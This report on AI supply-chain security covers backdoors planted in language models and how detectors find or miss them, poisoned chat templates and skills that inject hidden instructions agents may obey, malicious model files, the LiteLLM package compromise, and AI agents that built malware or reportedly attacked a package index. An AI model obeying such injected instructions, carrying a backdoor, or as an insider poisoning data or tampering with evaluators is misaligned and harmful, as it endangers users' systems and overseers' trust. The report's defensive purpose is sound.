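Questioning the trained model works better than filtering its data, but it has limits. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The judge did much worse on a version of the attack in which the slant appeared only after a trigger. The experiments cover only preferences and short answers, and the researchers did not formally test whether human readers would notice anything.

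### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A hospital that downloads a model usually cannot see the training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the finished model. The largest public effort to develop ways of detecting them was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST and others ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results.

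The teams mostly used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender can compare the model with similar ones known to be clean or backdoored. In large models, the traces of a backdoor disappear among the other weights. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

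The results for trigger inversion are given as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best team scored above 0.90 in 15 of 17 rounds, which covered images, text, games and security software. Some teams did far worse. In one round of image models, the scores were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. Detectors also needed substantial reworking for each new kind of model.

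Two teams scored an AUC of 1.00 in a 2024 round with large language models, but the conditions were favourable. Triggers and responses were fixed strings, and the organisers admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor would have fallen far short of that threshold. An AUC also measures how well a detector ranks many models. The hospital has only one model and needs to know what score is too high. Reese and colleagues themselves conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

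A model trained on unpoisoned data may still learn to identify cows by a grassy background, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A detector that flags the shortcut has found a real weakness but no evidence of tampering.

Newer methods try to do without comparison models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data. The researchers found that a backdoored model, given only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, often produces fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests them in the model. A fragment is a likely trigger if it draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner does not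 need to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It needs access to the model's weights, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would be unusable on a hub with two million models, but it would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

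If a backdoor's trigger is a topic or a tone, there may be no memorised phrase for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional world. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered the scanner's basic premise on one model, not the complete scanner, but Microsoft also acknowledges that the method works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

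Weight analysis has also improved, at least for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that identifies part of the trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights, with no comparison set and without running the model. It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight more models, trained with a penalty designed to defeat the statistic, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but not overall. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore make its overall ranking wrong, even if they can't remove every trace of the trigger.

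Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. In a study within TrojAI, researchers trained simple classifiers called linear probes to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.935, with 0.998 when the attacker's text had always come directly after the trigger in training and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. These probes learned from examples containing the actual trigger, which a defender does not normally have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes that were trained without the trigger and scored above 0.99, but on models that researchers had built for such tests.

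### Removing a backdoor

A defender who finds a backdoor would like to remove it and keep the model, which may have been expensive to train, but Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. One of TrojAI's better methods, for image models, corrects the network's internal activity when an input looks suspicious. It reduced the attack success rate to 7% and left accuracy on clean images at 96%. Deleting suspicious weights reduced the success rate only to 24% and cut the accuracy of the backdoored models to 71%. The correction method learned from 288 image models, half of them backdoored, so it depends on having many examples of similar attacks.

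Disabling the part of a model that recognises a backdoor's trigger may not disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers built language models that switched to French or German after a trigger, then looked for the internal features involved. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features, in the stream of information that passes between the model's layers, did stop the switch.

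Retraining a model for safety can make a backdoor harder to detect. Reese and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Anthropic in which a backdoor survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in more of the tests but still had the backdoor.

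### Insiders and stolen access

An insider at the organisation that trains a model can add poisoned data after the data has been filtered, alter the training code, or fine-tune a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and put it back. They can also run the organisation's own backdoor scanner on the altered model before anyone else checks it, and keep adjusting the model until the scanner finds nothing.

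*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, rates insider threats as moderately likely. It notes that junior researchers and engineers often have direct access to training pipelines, data and weights, and attract less notice than executives. The insider might also be an AI system, since developers increasingly use their models to help build new ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee or model could poison synthetic training text, corrupt the tasks used in post-training, or tamper with the automated evaluators that grade a new model's answers.

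These are assessments of what could happen, and few actual cases are on record. The closest that Reese and colleagues found is that of an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Their account rests on a Reuters report citing Chinese media, and few details are public. The other insider cases they list, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern alleged theft of code or trade secrets. Those people had the kind of access a saboteur would need, but nobody accused them of changing a model. TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated backdoor attack when they were run on models from public repositories, but the detectors' limits make this only mildly reassuring.

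An outsider can gain similar power by breaking into the system that stores the weights. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws in SAP's AI platform that let them reach other customers' private files, and flaws at Hugging Face that gave them access to public and private models. According to Reese and colleagues, flaws of this kind could let an attacker modify the models. Nobody is known to have used the ones Wiz found to plant a backdoor.

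## Downloaded models: files that run code when they are loaded

A backdoor in the weights causes harm through the model's output. A downloaded model can also cause harm when its weights are good, because the download includes other material that a computer may run as a program. If an attacker has hidden code in that material and the hospital's engineers load the model on their server, the code runs with the same permissions as their own software. It can collect passwords, read patient records or install a program that remains after the engineers delete the model.

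### Pickle and weights-only files

Saving a model means turning objects in a computer's memory into a file. Deserialization turns the file back into objects. Python, the language of most AI software, has its own format for this, called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call functions. This lets pickle save almost anything, but it also lets whoever makes the file run commands on the computer that loads it. The commands run during loading, so they can do damage before anyone uses the model.

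Weights-only formats leave out the instructions, so a program that reads the file has nothing to execute. In safetensors, the best known of them, a header lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, still uses pickle but has a restricted mode that accepts only arrays of numbers and a few simple types. This mode has been on by default since version 2.6.

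However, the numbers are useless without code that defines the network they belong to. As Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, someone who receives only the weights has to import, download or copy this code. Standard libraries include the code for common types of network, but the code for an unusual one may come from the same repository as the weights (the folder of files that a hub keeps for each model), in which case the hospital would be running the publisher's code after all.

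Some formats try to store a complete model safely by describing its structure as data. Keras, another framework, does this and has a "safe mode" meant to block embedded code. Digregorio and colleagues analyzed model-sharing tools that advertise their security and found six previously unknown flaws. Each flaw let someone build a model that ran any code they chose, and some were the first officially registered flaws in Keras's safe mode. These formats are probably hard to secure because the software that loads them has to find and run code for every component the file names. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that reassuring terms in the documentation strongly influenced how safe people felt.

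### Repository code and configuration files

When a model needs its own code, Hugging Face's Transformers library runs it only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. The model's configuration file specifies which Python files to use. These files can do anything a program can do, whatever format the weights are in.

Other software has run code from a model's configuration without such agreement. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, an account of the security company's work for Hugging Face, describes a flaw in Keras that let custom components run code despite the framework's safety features. Datasets can be dangerous in the same way. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a dataset's loading code and configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

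### Chat templates

A language model takes its input as one continuous piece of text, so other software first has to put the user's question, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the layout the model learned in training. A small program supplied with the model, called a chat template, controls this step. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

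A malicious template can run commands on the computer if the software that fills it in does not restrict what it can do. It can also add instructions to the model's input that the user never sees. Pillar Security (2025) described hidden instructions that take effect only when the user's question contains certain words. The result resembles a backdoor, but the weights are clean, so a detector that examines only the weights will miss it.

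Pillar Security also found that a hub's web page could show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. The company reported this to Hugging Face and to the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither treated it as a flaw in its own platform, and both left users to vet the models.

By November 2026 attackers were using malicious templates. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five malicious GGUF models, from two accounts, that a security researcher at malspark found on Hugging Face. In two of the models, the attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of the file, a part that the software running the model never reads. The templates in these two models were clean at first, but on 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. A user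 who pasted the command into a terminal would start the hidden program, which stole browser passwords and recorded keystrokes.

The other three models targeted people who let AI agents run commands. When a question contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. An agent might follow the instruction without the user pasting anything.

These models infected a computer only if the user ran the command; loading them was not enough. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November and 2,807 times when Hugging Face removed them two days later, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report by 黃. The number of infections may be much lower, since many users would not have run the command and the early downloads did not contain it.

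The same report quotes a warning that switching to safetensors would not stop every attack. The format does not allow extra data after the weights, so the attacker could not have hidden the Windows program there. But safetensors models also come with chat templates, in separate files, and an attacker can poison those just as well.

### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog found a supposed version of a small Llama model on Hugging Face that contained code that steals credentials. As ThreatRoundup reports in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog was highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

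The fake model could attack in three ways. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and its chat template tried to run commands. PyTorch's restricted mode would have blocked the pickle files, and Transformers would have confined the template, although some servers fill in templates without this protection. Neither protection would have helped a user who had turned on `trust_remote_code`, because the malicious Python files would have run before the library read any weights.

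The code collected passwords and keys from the server's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to suspicious addresses could easily miss this, because its model servers connect to Hugging Face all the time. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting these servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the attacking agent set off the code in its own test run, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, since renamed, published another model. This one had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to find in it, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on anyone else's machine.

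### How scanners work and what they miss

Hugging Face checks every uploaded file for known viruses and lists the suspicious modules that each pickle file would import, according to Digregorio and colleagues. It also shows results from Protect AI and JFrog scanners. Protection on other hubs is weaker or harder to judge. Kaggle, for example, does not publicly document any virus or pickle scanning of its users' models.

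A basic pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they call against a list of dangerous ones. But many functions are dangerous only in certain uses. JFrog (2025) gives the example of `getattr`, a Python function that finds part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands, though ordinary image-recognition models use it too.

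JFrog examined every model on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of the warnings to be false alarms. It also counted over 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. JFrog published these figures to announce its own scanner, and nobody else seems to have checked them. Still, the example shows how false alarms on this scale could arise, and users who see so many are likely to start ignoring them.

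Scanners also miss real threats. JFrog found a model marked as safe whose pickle file called a function from the trusted Transformers library. The function downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, as heise online reported in *Hugging Face*. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* explains that the models were compressed in an unusual way to get past the hub's scanner.

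A scan can also come too late. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious model that had been on the hub for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. By then, some scanners had reported no problem and the others had not yet run. The supposed language model was only 10.2 kilobytes, so anyone who checked its size could have seen that something was wrong. These details come from one researcher, halaali198.

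The two companies disagree about what a scanner should report. Protect AI flags any file that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog extracts the code and tries to work out what it does. The stricter rule seems better for a hospital, which can often find the same or a similar model in safetensors and so loses little by rejecting a harmless file. But a public hub that blocked every such file would remove thousands of legitimate models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in most cases Hugging Face flags a problem but lets users download the model at their own risk.

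### Unsafe files and malicious models

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face range from five to more than 50,000.

| Source | Date of data | Models | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | April 2025 | 51,700 | Models with any "unsafe" or "suspicious" finding, among 1.41 million repositories |
| Nguyen and colleagues | January 2026 | 16,977 | Models listed as vulnerable in Protect AI's public database |
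| malspark, in ThreatRoundup | November 2026 | 5 | Malicious GGUF models, in a scan of 3.27 million repositories |

Protect AI's number is large because the company counts files that can run code, whether or not they do anything harmful. The 51,700 models are about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned. It reported 352,000 issues in them, or almost seven per model, because a model can have several files and a file can have several issues. One test repository has five findings in the database, which Palo Alto Networks now runs.

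An earlier Protect AI scan of over 400,000 models found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, or about 0.8%. The company has since extended its scanner to recognise more formats and more kinds of problem. The higher share in 2025 may therefore be due more to changes in the scanner than to changes in the models.

Nguyen and colleagues took their list from the same database nine months after Protect AI's count, but their list has a third as many models. They do not explain the difference. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database labels models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, so Nguyen and colleagues may have left out those labelled only as suspicious.

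Their list also contains models that are almost certainly harmless. The one that appears most often in other people's code is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing software. Another is YOLO11, Ultralytics' image-recognition model. JFrog's example of a false alarm came from a YOLO model, so YOLO11 may be on the list for the same reason.

The five models from malspark's scan are the only ones in the table that someone clearly built to attack users. ThreatRoundup's account of the scan mentions 572,184 chat templates and the GGUF files, but no check of pickle files. The scan also took place on a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the repositories of the agent-built credential stealer. Five is therefore a minimum for one kind of attack, and the total number of malicious models could be much higher.

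As a very rough estimate, fewer than 700 of the 16,977 models would be real threats if JFrog's 96% also applied to them. Some of those would probably be demonstrations by security researchers, like one model JFrog describes whose hidden code only opens the Windows calculator.

### Flagged models in other software

A dangerous file on a hub can do harm only when someone loads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 flagged models named in public code, in 21,313 places across 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some of these projects produce ready-to-install packages, for a total of 185. On Hugging Face, 1,239 public web applications refer to at least one flagged model.

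Nguyen and colleagues identified 419 fine-tuned derivatives of 136 flagged models, with 22,963 downloads between them. Only 43 of the derivatives are flagged themselves, although some of the others may never have been scanned. Fine-tuning normally writes the weights to a new file without any code from the old one, so the people most at risk are those who loaded the original to fine-tune it. But derivatives can keep the old file format. Of 24 derivatives of one popular text classifier, only four had moved to safetensors.

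To find recurring patterns in how projects load the models, the researchers turned the code into diagrams of how data moves through it and used a program to pick out the most common arrangements. Merging duplicates left 195 patterns. In some, the code passes the model's name straight to a loading function, and in others it first stores the name in a variable or passes it to another part of the project. Sometimes the code loads the model only under a certain condition, such as when there is no local copy.

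The patterns contained no provenance checks, no hash comparisons and no attempts to clean the file. Their conditions only determined which model to load or whether to download it. The method detects what many projects have in common, so it would miss a rare check in a single project.

The researchers also checked whether projects loaded the models with known weaknesses in a way that left those weaknesses exploitable. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 vulnerable. In 272 cases, the loading function offered no protection against malicious pickle files. In another 261, protection was available but the programmer had left out the setting or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved code that can run while a Keras or TensorFlow model is in use. Separately, 48 places in the code turned on `trust_remote_code`.

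The figure of 553 out of 554 probably overstates the danger, because the researchers counted code as vulnerable if it did not mention the protective setting. PyTorch now applies its restricted mode by default, and Keras turns on safe mode by default for its current file format, so a project with up-to-date software may be protected even if its code does not mention the setting. Whether it is protected depends on the installed version, which the code often does not show.

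The patterns also suggest where to put a warning, because many frameworks download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, whichever function the programmer calls. Nguyen and colleagues propose that these shared functions warn users, or ask for their approval, when they request a flagged model. At present the warning is on the model's web page, which a program doesn't read when it downloads the model.

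### Impersonated models and reused names

Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name followed by a model name. Anyone can open an account and give a model the same name as a famous one, so the user has to notice that the account is wrong.

OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and in May 2026 many users may not have noticed that a repository with the same name came from a different account, Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script pretended to prepare a model while it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

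The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake, and it makes the download count hard to believe too. Users who checked the model's popularity before downloading it would have been falsely reassured. The number of victims is unknown.

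HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Most of these used the names of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

An attacker can also claim a name before the real model exists. One of the accounts in malspark's investigation had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. Anyone who searched for one of these models on release day might have found the attacker's repository first.

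An attacker who gains a trusted service's privileges can impersonate it. Hugging Face has a bot that converts models from the unsafe pickle format to safetensors and offers the new files to the models' owners. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let its researchers pose as this bot. They could have spread unsafe files by proposing changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot.

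Account names can also change hands. A program that loads a model by name downloads whatever is stored under that name at the time. If a hub lets someone register the name of a deleted account, the new owner can put different files at the old address, and existing programs will download them. Expired domains in image datasets create the same weakness. Renaming an account can also help an attacker avoid suspicion, as it may have done for the account behind the credential stealer.

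Hugging Face recommends that programs request one exact version of a model, identified by a hash, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing forces anyone to do so. A program that does this will not accept a new owner's files or a template that someone changed after the engineers tested the model. Requesting an exact version does not protect against a version that was malicious from the start, and it does not show who published that version. Showing that would require a digital signature from the real developer.

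## Third-party packages, tools and services

Requesting one exact version, which programmers call pinning, is also a good precaution with software packages. A project that doesn't pin a package installs the newest version its rules allow, even if an attacker uploaded it ten minutes ago.

### 48 projects and the packages behind them

Cesarano and Monperrus tried to measure how much outside software an AI system needs. They listed the jobs software does in such a system, from managing training runs to storing finished models, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept only projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog.

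The resulting 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing those packages' own dependencies all the way down gives 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so for each line in a project they choose, engineers also take on almost four lines they didn't choose. About 60% of the projects' own code is in general infrastructure, such as software for automation and monitoring. An attacker who compromises an infrastructure component may reach data collection, training and deployment at once.

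Few organisations would install all 48 projects, so the total for a hospital would be smaller. But the count includes only the direct dependencies of components written in C and C++, and leaves out software such as graphics drivers. The number of lines is a poor measure of risk, because an attacker needs only one package that many people install automatically.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a third-party package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Saint-Luc uses it to control access to its model. Computers around the world install it 15 to 20 million times a week, and many of them hold keys to AI services and cloud accounts.

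The attack began with a different program, Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the break-in to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system on GitHub and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.

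On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with sufficient control of a repository can point it somewhere else. Projects that had used the same tag for years began receiving the attackers' code. It collected keys and passwords before running a normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. The Trivy team contained the attack about three hours later.

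LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that made this dangerous. The project had not pinned Trivy, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

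At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the Python Package Index, where most Python programmers get their packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

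LiteLLM "believes" that the attackers got in through Trivy, and other evidence supports this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same cause without qualification, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both attacks to one campaign. Aqua Security's description of the malicious scanner is also consistent with this explanation, since the scanner was built to steal this kind of credential.

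### Discovery and reach

A bug in the litellm malware led to its discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the code kept starting new copies of itself until an engineer's computer crashed. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which first concluded that the strange processes were harmless and probably its own. It found the malware after 27 minutes, once he had told it to keep looking.

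The malicious versions were almost certainly available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, as PyPI reports. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, but the transcript in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* records a successful download of the malware at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. It also records an email to PyPI in the same minute, which matches the time PyPI gives for the first report it received.

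PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. FutureSearch's figure of 46,996 covers only the first 46 minutes. Neither figure is the number of victims, because an automated system may download a package many times and version 1.82.7 did nothing on computers that never loaded the server component.

One known victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reports that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Unconfirmed reports claimed that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets. According to The Record, Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms. The company had an interest in saying so, but the number of downloads makes the claim believable. An intruder who can read a data supplier's files may also be able to change them, so a bad software package at one stage of the supply chain could be used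 to poison training data at another.

### Which precautions worked

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) were safe because the image pins its dependencies. People who had an older version and did not upgrade that day were also safe.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. If traffic that morning was at its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there were some 258,000 installations while the malware was available, and 119,000 is 46% of that.

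FutureSearch also examined the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 88% allowed the malicious versions.

| Rule for LiteLLM's version | Packages | Malicious versions allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Range that included them | 383 | Yes |
| Range that excluded them | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

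Most of these authors had a good reason to leave the version range open. If two packages require different versions of LiteLLM, they can't be installed together, so authors allow a range and expect whoever builds the final application to pin everything. That is usually done with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies. A lock file protects only the application it belongs to, so a person who installs one of the 2,054 permissive packages without a lock file still gets the newest version of LiteLLM.

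Hashes matter as much as version numbers. The Trivy attackers moved tags that projects had treated as fixed, and GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Only projects that had specified the code by its full hash were sure to get what they had tested. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many programmers use to record their packages, saves versions without hashes.

However, pinning also keeps out security fixes until someone updates the project, and updates can break it. Incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems in the developer posts that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

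PyPI therefore also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases younger than, say, three days. This would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also have blocked the malicious releases of telnyx, a package the campaign reached three days later, because PyPI quarantined them in under four hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and some automatic updating tools already make one.

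A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. PyPI relies on researchers who scan new uploads, but the first warning about LiteLLM seems to have come from a company that had installed it. If everyone waited three days, attackers would also have reason to write malware that stays inactive for longer than that.

### Changes at PyPI and LiteLLM

PyPI now quarantines a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It quarantined telnyx this way, but almost two hours after the first report. In July 2026, PyPI said it had begun to reject new files for releases more than 14 days old, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Until then, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and projects that pinned that version without a hash might have installed it. PyPI knew of no case where this had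 happened.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and had outside specialists examine its code. Its new build system, which Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, runs security scans in isolation and handles publishing in a separate repository. It publishes to PyPI with short-lived credentials, through PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, and signs the Docker images so that users can check where they came from.

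FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack, because there would have been no permanent PyPI token to steal. That is plausible for March, when the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded their files directly. But LiteLLM reports that on 21 October 2026 its own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Users who checked the origin of that release would have confirmed that it came from LiteLLM.

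Cesarano and Monperrus had warned that a compromised build system can attach valid signatures to malicious software. They cited the March attack as an example, which conflicts with LiteLLM's account of it, but the October release fits the warning well. An Amazon scanner found nothing harmful in 1.107.0, according to its assessment in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. The scanner probably missed something, since LiteLLM is unlikely to call its own release malicious without good reason.

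Other AI packages have also been attacked. On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security discovered an attack on PyPI involving the AI developer Mistral. LiteLLM reported that the attack had not affected its own software. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which attackers exploited a flaw to publish malicious versions of the Ultralytics image-recognition package, which secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Developers noticed a problem with the published package and worked out the cause together on GitHub. Formal vulnerability databases can take over a year to list a problem, so a hospital that watches only those databases could hear of such an attack far too late.

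### Package names invented by language models

Attackers can spread malware without compromising an existing package, using a technique programmers call slopsquatting. Language models that write code sometimes import packages that don't exist, because they produce names that fit the context and have no list of real packages to check them against. Installing such a package usually fails. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, so an attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, note which invented names recur, and upload malware under those names.

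Registering an invented package name is a variant of typosquatting, in which the attacker registers a misspelling of a well-known name. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, many of them typosquats, and people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. An invented name may be harder to spot than a misspelling because there is no genuine package to compare it with.

The precautions that worked against the LiteLLM attack are much weaker here. A three-day cooldown does not help if the attacker registered the name a month ago, and a lock file will preserve the attacker's package once someone has installed it. A signature would prove only that the package came from its owner, who is the attacker. It is better to check a package's history before installing it for the first time, or to let developers install only from an approved list. This is especially important with AI agents that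 write code and install the packages it needs, since no person may see the package's name.

### Tools and skills for AI agents

Agents also have add-ons, including tool servers and skills. A tool server is a program that gives an agent new functions, such as searching a database or sending email. Many tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task, often with scripts that the agent can run.

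Both can do harm in two ways. Their code may run with the permissions of the user who installed them, so it can read the same files and passwords as that user. Their text also goes into the model's input, where a hostile instruction can work much like one in a malicious chat template. For example, a skill might include an instruction to copy a configuration file to an outside address as a routine "backup". A reviewer can read a skill, unlike model weights, but a malware scanner that looks for dangerous code may miss a harmful instruction written in plain English.

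The FutureSearch case shows how an add-on can undo other precautions. The engineer's own project pinned LiteLLM to an old, safe version. But Cursor, his code editor, also started an MCP plugin, apparently an old one of the company's own, which depended on LiteLLM without a suitable limit on the version. The plugin downloaded the malicious release six minutes after it was uploaded, without anyone asking for an update. After the engineer deleted the malware, reopening Cursor set off the malicious package again. An organisation that pins the packages in its main application therefore has to do the same for every plugin its staff use.

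A tool server hosted by someone else is harder to control because the host can change its code or function descriptions at any time, and the customer has no copy to pin to a fixed version.

AI agents may attack the services that distribute packages. According to Willison, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the package index for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026, and that the attack had not been disclosed.

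### Hosted models that change without notice

Customers who rent a model have the same difficulty as users of a remote tool server. They send text to the provider and get an answer from whatever model is running that day. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A change of that size in how a model handles drug doses or abbreviations would matter a great deal to a hospital.

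They write that customers had no version selector for returning to an earlier model. This is too strong as a general rule, since some providers offer dated versions that customers can request by name. A dated version still gives less assurance than a pinned file, because the provider decides how long to keep it available and the customer cannot compute a hash to check that the model is the same one as last week.

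A change can also disrupt parts of the system that the customer controls. Engineers write prompts and set up filters to suit the way one model behaves. If the provider replaces that model, they can restore their own files but not the model those files were written for. Similar problems occur within a single organisation. Software that searches documents by meaning often uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, and an index built with one embedding model does not work properly with another. An engineer who updates the model without rebuilding the index will get worse search results, but probably no error message.

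Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lock file for the whole AI system, which would record the model, prompts, index and filters that engineers tested together. For hosted models, they suggest contracts that bind the provider to a fixed, cryptographically identified version. They also propose that the software attach the versions of all these parts to every answer, so that engineers could trace a decline in quality to the part that changed. Standard software for running models does not yet do this.

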